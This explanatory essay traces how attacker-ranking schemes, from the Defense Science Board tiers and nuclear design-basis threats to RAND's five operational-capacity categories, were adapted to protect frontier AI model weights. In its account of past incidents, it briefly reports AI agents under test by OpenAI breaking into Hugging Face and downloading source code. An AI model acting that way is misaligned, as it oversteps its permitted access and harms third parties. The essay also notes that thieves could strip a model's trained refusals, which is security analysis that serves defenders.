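# How attacker tiers from before AI were adapted to protect AI model weights

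## What model weights are and why defenders rank attackers

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They determine what the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the limits its developer places on customers. Developers and governments worry most about the weights of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Since 2023, companies, researchers and lawmakers have written rules for protecting those weights, and many of the rules start from a ranked list of attackers, from hobbyists up to the intelligence services of the strongest states. Ranking attackers is an older practice. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, sorted them into six tiers in 2013, and nuclear regulators write a "design-basis threat", an official description of the attacker that a protected site must be able to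 stop.

### The file and its size

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer, and ends with a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. A training program compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this until the predictions are good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the trained weights as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. Running a model requires both the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers connect.

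A trillion weights stored at two bytes each, a common format, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow, which it thought would help defenders because a very large file is harder to copy unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker is not there in person with a USB drive, so the weights have to leave over the server's own network connection, and a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one. If the attacker can compress the file first, its size protects it less.

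Developers are also limited in how far they can isolate a commercial model's weights, because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour. *CloakLM* (2026) contrasts training, which tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, with the later work of answering customers, which is spread over rented processors and shared data centres. The same weights stay there unchanged through millions of requests.

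### What a thief gains

RAND chose to study weights, ahead of training data or source code, because weights combine the results of expensive computing, data and the developer's own improvements in method. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of processor that AI developers use), at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Those figures are for 2023 models. In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, put investment in the most powerful models at billions of dollars.

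According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it. One is computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The other is the model's architecture, which is much smaller than the weights and harder to keep secret, and which a thief might infer from the weights.

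A stolen weights file contains neither the training data nor the code, and the thief cannot learn from it how to build the next model. A rival who steals a model catches up only to the time that model was made, and must then steal again or learn to build models to keep pace.

Theft also removes the developer's control over use. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can watch requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in 2026 when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to the company's oversight of a closed system. A developer can do none of this with a stolen copy. Some safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that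 whoever holds the weights could remove these refusals and redistribute an unconstrained version. The developer also cannot recall the file once copies have spread.

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. RAND leaves these models out of its analysis, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. But they do affect the value of stealing a secret model, which depends roughly on how much better it is than the models anyone can download, and that margin changes. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but outperforms some closed frontier models in certain categories.

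### Theft, imitation and tampering

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping it unaltered. Stealing weights breaks confidentiality, and the developer may not notice because the thief takes a copy and the original still works. An attacker breaks integrity by tampering with the weights, or the files that accompany them, so that the model does something its owner never intended.

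RAND's study acknowledges that integrity matters but covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. That limit is reasonable for one study, though conclusions about thieves do not carry over to saboteurs. The size of the weights hinders a thief, who has to move terabytes out of a data centre, but not a saboteur, who may only need to change a small part of a file in place. Linford (2026) reported a case of tampering with publicly shared models in the newsletter item *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*. A scan of 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found five that hid malware. The five had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The malicious material was in the templates, which format a user's input before it reaches the model.

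Distillation is hard to classify as either theft or ordinary use. A competitor sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the original's abilities without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, but *Aggressive Compression* excludes it. Most discussion of weight security also uses "theft" to mean only taking the file.

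### Ways in

An attack vector is a distinct way to gain or advance access to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them, from guessing passwords to military takeover. Some cost very little, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so installing every update on time does not protect against it.

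A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target gets from outside, such as a software component or a contractor. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #192* that friendly testers exploited flaws in third-party products in October 2026 to get into the Slack workspace where Anthropic's staff exchange messages.

An air gap separates a computer from all outside networks. Attackers sometimes get across air gaps, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot keep the working copy behind a strict air gap.

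An insider threat comes from a person who already has legitimate access. RAND interviewed 32 experts, and concern about insiders was one of the points they came to agree on. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing warns investors about people who might seek a job there under a false identity and employees whom outsiders might pressure into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

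### Why defenders rank attackers

No developer can stop every attacker. RAND notes that severe breaches have struck US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data could also slow a company's work, as ProtoThema observes, and a laboratory that tried to shut out every conceivable spy would have trouble doing research at all. A developer therefore has to specify which attackers its security plan is meant to stop. Otherwise, nobody can test a claim that the weights are secure, and a board or regulator cannot tell whether a breach resulted from bad work or from an attacker the plan never covered.

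A company could name its attackers privately, and many do. General frameworks such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own needs. RAND objects that organisations then reach wildly different ideas of what robust security requires. That may be harmless when a firm risks only its own money, but when a model's theft could endanger other people, outsiders need some way to compare companies' security plans. A shared ranking gives them common terms for doing so. RAND concedes that a predefined list can draw attention away from the needs of the particular organisation using it.

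Ranking attackers combines three separate qualities, capability, intent and access, into a single order. Capability is what an attacker can do, given its people, skills, money and tools. Intent covers whether it wants these particular weights and how much it will spend and risk to get them. Access is the position it starts from. For example, an engineer with permission to read the weights may need no hacking skill. A large intelligence service may have all the skills it needs but no interest in a given company, or only enough interest for a routine attempt.

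RAND accounts for intent partly by ranking operations instead of organisations, so the same intelligence service falls into its fourth category on a standard operation and its fifth on a top-priority one. Access is harder to rank because an attacker can acquire it. RAND's attack vectors include bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, all of which let an attacker with money and patience gain insider access. A ranking that treats access as fixed will therefore underestimate an attacker who is prepared to wait.

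Ranking attackers is different from ranking defences, although the two rankings often share numbers. RAND has five categories of attacker capacity and five security levels, and it defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level can likely thwart. Security level 3, for example, corresponds to the category that contains cybercrime syndicates and insiders. According to ProtoThema, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's scale. That rating describes the companies' defences, not which attackers are targeting them. The match between the scales is also an estimate. RAND describes the measures it lists for each level as a likely minimum, and says that deciding which real systems meet them is challenging and even controversial. A company could therefore adopt every listed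 measure and still lose its weights to an attacker the level is meant to stop.

### The record of leaks and thefts

Few leaks of leading AI models are publicly documented. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral, close to GPT-4 in performance, whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. Meta had already been sharing its model with outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both were failures to control access, which a ranking of attackers by hacking skill would not have predicted.

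Theft in the stricter sense is even less well documented. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The prominent incidents reported in 2026 come close but are not examples of it. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained use of Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had described as too dangerous to release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They could use the running model, but nothing in Fortune's account suggests that they had the file. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where they downloaded source code and other information,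 as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. ProtoThema's account in December describes weaknesses in the two companies' defences and reports no theft.

This lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The highest-ranked attackers are the least likely to appear in the public record.

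It also means that nobody could rank weight thieves by studying past weight thefts. RAND had to rely on expert judgement and on break-ins at other kinds of target, and older fields already had rankings of their own. There are three questions about how those rankings carried over to AI. Which of their assumptions about attackers did the designers of the new frameworks keep? Which attackers did companies and lawmakers then choose to plan for? And do the resulting categories fit a state that pursues its aims over decades and can spend years getting one person hired?

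## Before 2023: the Defense Science Board tiers, other attacker scales and the design-basis threat

The six attacker tiers come from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the report of an 18-month study by a 24-person task force. The Department of Defense had asked the task force how to make military systems withstand cyber attack and how to measure progress. The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from an opponent that combined hacking with all its military and intelligence resources. It also thought that protecting every military system from such an opponent was neither feasible nor affordable. The tiers helped the task force separate the attackers that the Department could hope to keep out from those it would have to handle in some other way.

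### The six tiers

The Defense Science Board task force ranked attackers by skill and resources, which show most clearly in how attackers get the software or hardware flaws they use. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly use flaws that are already public. Those in Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws, even in well-protected systems.

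| Tier | Attacker | What sets the tier apart | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who run attacks that others wrote | They depend on others for the malicious code, its delivery and the plan | Phishing: malicious code in an email from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced people | They build their own tools from publicly known flaws | Spear-phishing: the email seems to come from someone the target knows |
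| III | Skilled data thieves | They find and use unknown malicious code, hide deep in the operating system, and steal from executives and other key users to sell to criminals | None |
| IV | Criminal or state teams | Organised, well-funded professionals discover new flaws and write the code to exploit them | The Flame virus, complex software that came to light in 2012 |
| V | States | They tamper with commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | Altered hardware placed in a target's system (Tiers V and VI) |
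| VI | States | They combine hacking with spies and military means, and can do so at scale | Soviet bugs in US embassy typewriters |

The Board drew the tiers as a pyramid, because a vast number of people can mount a Tier I or II attack and only a few states can mount one at Tier V or VI. It named the United States, China and Russia as examples. At the bottom, an attacker could buy a ready-made toolkit for between $40 and $4,000.

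The tiers are defined by different criteria. Tier III includes a motive, selling stolen data to criminals, so a skilled hacker who sells nothing does not clearly belong to any tier. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in the size and organisation of its teams. Tier VI also depends on scale. The Board accepted that a state could probably penetrate almost any single target with Tier VI methods and enough time, and reserved the tier for states that can run many such operations at once. The report is also inconsistent about the line between Tiers II and III. Its summary divides them by whether the attacker finds new flaws, but its second chapter opens by grouping people who build tools for known flaws with people who discover new ones, which would move Tier II into the middle class of attackers.

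A defender cannot tell an attacker's tier from the methods it uses. The Board expected strong attackers to use the simplest method that would work, so that they could hide among ordinary criminals and keep their best techniques secret. Even a Tier VI state might send a phishing email. Basic defences are worth having against such a state, because if simple methods fail, it must either give up or risk exposing more advanced ones. Simple methods were enough in 2013, when the Department's red teams, its own staff playing the attacker, invariably got into its networks with Tier I and II techniques. In exercises, small teams with little time usually did so much damage that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyber attack.

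States can also work through outside groups, which gives a middle-tier organisation access to higher-tier capabilities. The Board thought this especially likely in countries that separate the state from business less strictly than the United States does, and it acknowledged that the practice blurs the distinctions between its tiers. When a criminal group works for a state, its own budget and skills are a poor guide to what it can do.

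### The typewriters in Moscow

The Board's example of a Tier VI operation is the affair the Americans called Project Gunman. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters carrying Soviet bugs reached the US Embassy in Moscow and the US Mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced one internal part, the comb support bar, with an identical-looking device that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post.

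The bugs used a circuit design that engineers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had never seen. They sent data in short bursts to evade American bug-detecting equipment, and used parts of the typewriter as an antenna. Soviet officials had unrestricted access to the typewriters at customs checkpoints and could insert the bugs there. Over the years, the Soviet Union had planted so many hidden microphones in American missions that the Americans had come to assume it used no other kind of bug.

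The United States learned of the operation only because a friendly intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack warned it. Recovering the machines and finding the bugs still took several months. About 25 NSA engineers worked six days a week, using X-rays. When the X-rays showed something odd, the engineers first debated whether IBM had added memory circuits to the typewriter.

The Soviet engineers had created the fault themselves, so repairing known faults or installing updates could not have prevented the attack. The Board thought a modern version very feasible. An attacker could remove a chip from its packaging and put a different one inside. The replacement would pass every test and work normally until a trigger, such as a particular input or a set of coordinates, set it off. Since inspection was unlikely to find such a chip, the Board asked for more spying on adversaries' tools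 and plans, the kind of intelligence that had exposed the typewriters.

### Risk, and a policy for each pair of tiers

To turn the tiers into a policy, the task force defined risk as a function of three quantities:

risk = f(threat, vulnerability, consequence)

Threat consists of the attacker's intent and capability. Vulnerabilities are either "inherent" (the accidental flaws that every complex system has) or "operationally introduced" (flaws that an attacker plants, as in the typewriters). Consequences are either fixable or fatal to the system. The Board gave no units and no rule for combining the three, so the formula cannot produce a number and serves as a checklist of places to act. The task force looked for a credible way to reduce any of the three to zero, which would have greatly simplified the problem, and found none. It complained that the Department was spending much of its money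 and effort on inherent flaws alone and called a defence-only approach "a failed strategy".

The Board's policy for each pair of tiers acts on a different part of the formula, and for Tiers I and II that part is vulnerability. The Board thought ordinary defence would work against these tiers if the Department did it properly. It wanted minimum standards for every network, which it compared to building codes, along with better monitoring and automatic maintenance.

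Repairing known flaws does not stop an attacker who finds unknown ones, so for Tiers III and IV the Board added "consequence management", or limiting the damage of a successful attack. Commanders would need backup procedures and alternative plans, and the Department would have to isolate old systems it could no longer keep up to date.

The Board did not believe that defence could succeed against Tiers V and VI, so it relied on deterrence. A state that could get in might still choose not to attack if it expected to lose more than it gained. The threat of retaliation works only if the weapons for it survive the first attack, so the Board wanted the Department to make sure that its nuclear forces, and the communications that control them, would still work after a full-scale cyber attack. It also recommended offensive cyber weapons and a small conventional force, to give a president options short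 of nuclear war. That force would be separate from the rest of the military and its networks. As an illustration, the Board suggested setting aside 20 aircraft, identified by tail number, from a fleet of hundreds. Isolating them would reduce their capability somewhat in ordinary conditions, but hardening the entire military would have been too expensive for the Department.

The argument assumes that only a few states can reach the top tiers and that they all have a great deal to lose. Terrorist groups and lone attackers might not be deterred by anything, so the Board wanted real defences against the lower tiers. The argument also assumes that the United States could work out who had attacked it. The Board admitted that tracing an isolated cyber attack can be slow and difficult. It was confident only about tracing attacks large enough to harm the whole country, because these take planning,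 use several routes at once and usually leave clues.

Theft does not fit either part of this argument well. The ladder of responses is meant for catastrophic attacks, but a thief who quietly copies files causes no catastrophe and may leave few clues. The Board called the theft of weapons designs from the military and its contractors "staggering" and believed it could save a rival years of work on countermeasures. Yet it also wrote that foreign intrusions had been "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred". Anyone who applies the top of the 2013 scheme to model weights has to explain why deterrence would protect weights better than it had protected weapons designs.

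### Scales for factories and for threat reports

ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the industrial control systems that run factories, pipelines and power plants. It defines four security levels by the attacker each should resist. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to industrial control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and skills as Level 3 but with extensive resources and high motivation.

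An owner divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each, so the system that shuts down a dangerous process can have a higher target than the office network next to it. The levels therefore grade defences, as RAND's security levels later did, although each is defined by a type of attacker. The drawback is that resources and motivation rise together on the scale, so some attackers fit no single level. A furious former engineer with specialist knowledge and almost no money has the motivation of Level 4 but the resources of Level 2. The four qualities that define a level also don't include access, so the engineer's old password would make no difference to the rating.

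STIX, a data format that security teams use to exchange descriptions of attackers and attacks, lets analysts record an attacker's sophistication, resources and motivation separately. *STIX Version 2.0. Part 1* (2017), published by the standards body OASIS, has seven grades of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic", and six of resources, from a single individual to a government. Its ten motivations are unranked and include revenge, ideology and coercion, meaning that someone has blackmailed or threatened the attacker into acting. The separation is useful because, according to the standard, an innovative, highly skilled attacker may have few resources, while a barely skilled one may have those of an organised crime ring.

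STIX has separate labels for insiders, which cover contractors, consultants and temporary workers as well as regular employees. Labels can overlap, so an analyst can mark the same person as a disgruntled insider and a spy. The resulting profile is more accurate than a single number but harder to plan with, because the format gives defenders no way to judge whether a brilliant attacker with little money is more dangerous than a clumsy one with a lot.

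The committee's emails show that the sophistication grades derive from the Board's tiers. On 6 August 2016 Bret Jordan, a committee member, circulated a draft list of nine categories, several of which, such as "operator", "technician" and "architect", sounded like job titles. The next day Maroney (2016), in *Threat Actor Sophistication Levels*, endorsed another member's proposal to use the Board's tiers instead, arguing that the committee should adopt an "existing well vetted taxonomy" whenever it could. His email included the definitions of Tiers I to V but not Tier VI.

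Another member agreed in a later reply in *Threat Actor Sophistication Levels*, and liked the Board's distinction between using, finding and creating flaws. The member also traced the committee's existing grades to iSight, a security company, and warned that combining several taxonomies would cause confusion.

The committee combined them anyway. The definition of "strategic" in the 2017 standard repeats the Board's Tier V definition word for word. The entry for "innovator" begins with the Board's sentence on Tier IV and continues with the description of an innovator from STIX's older list, *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab 1.0*. The entry for "expert" follows Tier III but drops the remark about selling data to criminals, because the standard lists motives separately. The scale also ends at Tier V, so no grade of sophistication covers a state that uses both spies and break-ins. An analyst can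 still describe such a state by combining the labels "nation-state" and "spy" with government resources.

This is one of the best-documented links between attacker scales. The levels in ISA/IEC 62443 also resemble the Board's tiers, but that is weak evidence of a link, because any committee that ranks attackers is likely to think of skill and resources.

### The design-basis threat

Unlike threat analysts, nuclear regulators deal with power plants that need to know how many guards to hire, where to put barriers and what the guards must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, meets this need with design-basis threats. They have been in its regulations since 1979, and the NRC requires sites to defend against them "with high assurance".

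The current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, section 73.1 of the title on energy. It contains two design-basis threats. One concerns radiological sabotage, meaning an attack that could release radiation, and the other concerns the theft of large enough quantities of material such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The two attackers are almost identical:

- They are well trained, including in military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed".
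- They may attack as one group or several, through one entrance or many, by force, stealth or deception.
- They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating chemicals, and may arrive by land or water.
- They have knowledgeable help from inside, which may be passive, such as supplying information, or active, such as disabling alarms or joining the fight.

The Commission adds an internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land, a bomb on a boat, and "a cyber attack". The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs, which the NRC keeps in unreleased documents because an attacker who knew them could bring more people than the guards had planned for. The regulation gives no attributes for the cyber attack. It states that an attacker may carry a silenced rifle, but not whether the hackers can find new software flaws, which is the first thing the Defense Science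 Board's tiers would specify.

The description also varies between sites. According to the NRC (2005), the sabotage threat applies to power reactors and fuel facilities that handle the most sensitive material. Section 73.1 exempts some licensees from individual items, and one group that stores spent fuel does not have to plan for a bomb carried by boat.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2011 recommendations on physical protection describe a design-basis threat as the attributes of insiders and outsiders against which a protection system is designed and evaluated. They make state authorities, who have access to intelligence that a plant operator lacks, responsible for defining the threat. The operator then builds the protection. This keeps the operator from choosing a threat that is easy to defend against.

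Nuclear plants are evaluated against the design-basis threat as well as designed to withstand it. In the United States, the main test is a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe while the plant's guards try to stop it. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the NRC to hold such evaluations at least once every three years. These exercises are possible because the NRC describes the attackers closely enough for someone to play them. The regulation sets out their tactics and types of weapon, and the unreleased documents give their number. The Defense Science Board could find no metric that would directly predict whether a computer system was secure, and it thought no test would ever prove that one was. A force-on-force exercise does not prove that a plant is secure either, but it can show that a plant falls short of a standard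 that everyone involved knew in advance.

The NRC says that it reviews the threats regularly and revises them when circumstances change, but the last major revision took years. Plant security became a significant issue in Congress after the attacks of September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). On 29 April 2003 the NRC ordered existing licensees to meet tougher requirements. Congress then listed twelve factors, in the Energy Policy Act, for the Commission to consider in a new rule. In November 2005 the NRC proposed a rule to apply the requirements in the orders generally. The commissioners gave final approval on 29 January 2007, with four in favour and Gregory Jaczko dissenting in part, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007). The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) appeared in the Federal Register,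 the government's official journal, on 19 March, almost four years after the orders. The NRC could act faster than that only by issuing orders to companies it already licensed.

A design-basis threat is the strongest attack that a site's operator must be able to defeat. The regulation requires nothing of the operator against stronger attacks, however likely they are. The Board instead sorted attackers into six tiers and grouped the tiers into three pairs, each with its own policy. The tiers are more useful for deciding how to spend a defence budget, because they include attackers that nobody can stop and suggest what to do about them. They are much less useful to an inspector, because they don't set a standard that a site can pass or fail.

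Using a single line to define which attacks a plant must defend against also leads to disputes about where to draw it, as with aircraft. Section 73.1 covers land and water vehicles but still omits aircraft, even though they were the weapon in the 2001 attacks. The NRC dealt with aircraft outside the design-basis threat, so guards do not have to shoot down an airliner. Instead, according to the Congressional Research Service, a March 2009 rule required reactors to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats and strategies for limiting fires. The Board's recommendation for Tiers III and IV, to limit the damage from attacks that get through, follows the same reasoning.

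### Enemies of the state

Under section 50.13 of the same title, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a company applying to build or run a reactor also need not take measures "for the specific purpose" of protecting it from attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person", or from weapons that the United States uses in its own defence. In August 2007, five months after publishing the revised design-basis threat, the NRC added the same exclusion to its rules for newer types of licence in *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007).

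Neither section makes anyone else responsible for protecting the plant. The 1967 rule came from a dispute over the Turkey Point reactors in Florida. Paul Siegel, who opposed them, argued that the builder should have to plan for an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, answered that defending the country against hostile powers was the job of the armed forces and the agencies responsible for internal security. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* in 1968. The government as a whole is therefore responsible for the remaining protection, which it provides through air defences, intelligence, counter-espionage and the threat of retaliation. No regulation guarantees that these will be enough for a particular reactor.

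The words "for the specific purpose" narrow the exclusion, so an operator cannot drop a wall or a guard that it needs for some other reason, and a wall built to stop terrorists slows down soldiers too. The design-basis threat also includes attackers with military training, so an operator cannot dismiss an armed group by calling it an enemy force.

Still, section 73.1 sorts attackers by what they can do, and section 50.13 sorts them by who they are. The difference usually doesn't matter, because a foreign army would exceed the design-basis threat anyway. A foreign intelligence service is harder to classify. It might recruit one employee or send one piece of malicious code, and section 73.1 requires an operator to defend against both. But the service is also part of a foreign government, and section 50.13 lists sabotage on a foreign government's behalf among the acts it names. Guards and network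 engineers rarely know at the time who is behind an intrusion, so in practice they have to respond to what the attacker does.

The 1967 rule is a weak precedent for excusing a company from defending its model weights against foreign governments, because it covers "attacks and destructive acts" against reactors and similar facilities and does not mention theft. The NRC's design-basis threat for theft applies to sites that hold weapons-usable material, and it has no exception for thieves who work for a foreign state. The nuclear rules therefore left owners responsible for guarding material that an enemy could carry away and use, up to the limit that the government had set.

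## 2023 to 2024: RAND's five categories of attacker capacity

AI companies had no equivalent of the design-basis threat in 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that a White House executive order that year required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government how they protected their weights. A company could describe its protections, however, without saying which attackers they should stop. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published policies that tied security to how dangerous a model was. According to RAND, such policies often named the attackers a model needed protection from but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. RAND proposed a ranking of attackers that companies and lawmakers could share, with five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

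### From the interim report to the final one

RAND published an interim report in 2023. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, was not worried about the models of the day, but he told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter to national security within two years. That expectation explains why a study of commercial companies covers the most expensive state operations, which discussions of company security often leave out.

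RAND announced the final version of *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) on 30 May 2024 in a newsletter item, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. VentureBeat reported 40 "meaningfully distinct" attack vectors in the interim report, and the final version lists 38. VentureBeat's article does not identify the vectors that RAND dropped or merged, and it does not mention numbered attacker categories, so how much the categories changed between the two versions cannot be determined from it. The categories have been stable since the final version, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprinted the 2024 definitions with the same budgets and headcounts.

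Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Fourteen of these were senior staff, eight of them in information security, and four were independent experts. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats. In a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo said that the national security experts came from several countries and that the people he consulted worked on both attack and defence.

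RAND first defined the attacker categories in consultation with experts. It then compiled a list of attack vectors and looked for evidence that each had worked against real digital systems. Where public evidence was missing, it kept a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several reported real cases that had not been made public. Next, the experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each attacker category. Finally, RAND used those estimates to define five levels of defence.

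### The five definitions

RAND describes each category by the people, time and money that go into one operation, and by what the attacker has before it starts.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure already in place | Access already held | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who try the same attack on everyone |
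| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | None for the syndicate; significant access for the insider | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
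| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built over decades, with the same state resources | Access developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states value most |

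Each category's description sets an upper limit on capability. An operation belongs to OC2 if it is about as capable as, or less capable than, one capable person with several weeks and $10,000. The category titles are only examples, and the description takes precedence when the two conflict. A three-person crime syndicate with $5,000 is therefore not an OC3 attacker merely because it is a crime syndicate.

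The categories are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. RAND admits that real attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, and that putting them on one scale is a simplification. It advises a defender to pick the category that best fits an expected operation and then adjust for the differences.

RAND's categories differ in how much access the attacker has at the start. Attackers in OC1, OC2 and the criminal half of OC3 start with none. RAND does not set that condition for OC4, and at OC5 it includes access that the state has spent decades developing. An OC5 attacker may therefore already have a way into the company or one of its suppliers when the operation begins.

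### What the budgets pay for

The budget ceilings rise by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10, then 100, a millionfold increase overall. Labour rises more steadily. RAND does not specify how many days, weeks or months "several" means, or how many years an OC5 operation takes. If the number is four in each case, and a working year has 250 days or 50 weeks, the definitions give the following figures.

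| Category | Labour in person-years | Budget | Budget per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0.016 | $1,000 | $62,500 |
| OC2 | 0.08 | $10,000 | $125,000 |
| OC3 | 3.3 | $1 million | $300,000 |
| OC4 | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 4,000 | $1 billion | $250,000 |

Each step from OC2 upwards multiplies the labour by between 30 and 42, but the budget per person-year falls by two-thirds between OC3 and OC4. That fall doesn't depend on the choice of four, because the OC3 figure stays above the OC4 figure unless "several months" means a full year. The OC5 figure also stays above the OC4 figure unless the operation lasts ten years or more.

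RAND does not say whether the budgets include wages. If they do, a state's team of spies, hackers and break-in specialists costs less per person than a criminal gang. At $100,000 a person, the team would have little or nothing left for equipment, travel, bribes or software flaws. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of the price an analyst might put on a flaw that lets an attacker run code through Chrome. Five such flaws would use up a quarter of the OC4 budget.

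The OC4 figure makes more sense if it excludes wages. An intelligence service pays its staff whether or not it attacks a particular company, so the operation's budget need not include their salaries. A hobbyist at OC1 doesn't pay himself either. But the OC3 and OC5 budgets are large enough to cover wages, so RAND may not have excluded them at every level. It may have chosen round numbers instead. Either way, the ceilings are rough orders of magnitude, and a company should not treat $10 million as the full cost of an OC4 attack.

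State resources are the main difference between OC3 and OC4. The OC4 budget is only ten times larger, and some criminals could find $10 million, but they would still lack the legal cover to commit crimes with impunity and the ability to intercept communications across a whole country. RAND does not put a price on these resources.

### Costs that a state has already paid

An attacker deciding whether to go ahead considers the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more operation. Analysts often estimate how hard an attack is by adding up the cost of mounting it from nothing, but RAND objects that this misleads for states, because they develop tools once and use them many times.

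Suppose a state pays $500,000 for a browser flaw and uses it in 50 operations. The average cost is $10,000 per operation, the ceiling for an OC2 attacker. The fiftieth operation adds even less cost, because the state has already bought the flaw. A state may still save its best flaws for important targets because using them risks exposing them, the reason the Defense Science Board gave, rather than because of their price.

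The definitions list infrastructure separately from the budget because an attacker may already have infrastructure built for other purposes. If an attack would cost $50 million from scratch, a company would be wrong to conclude that no OC4 operation could afford it, since the attacker may have spent $45 million of that years ago.

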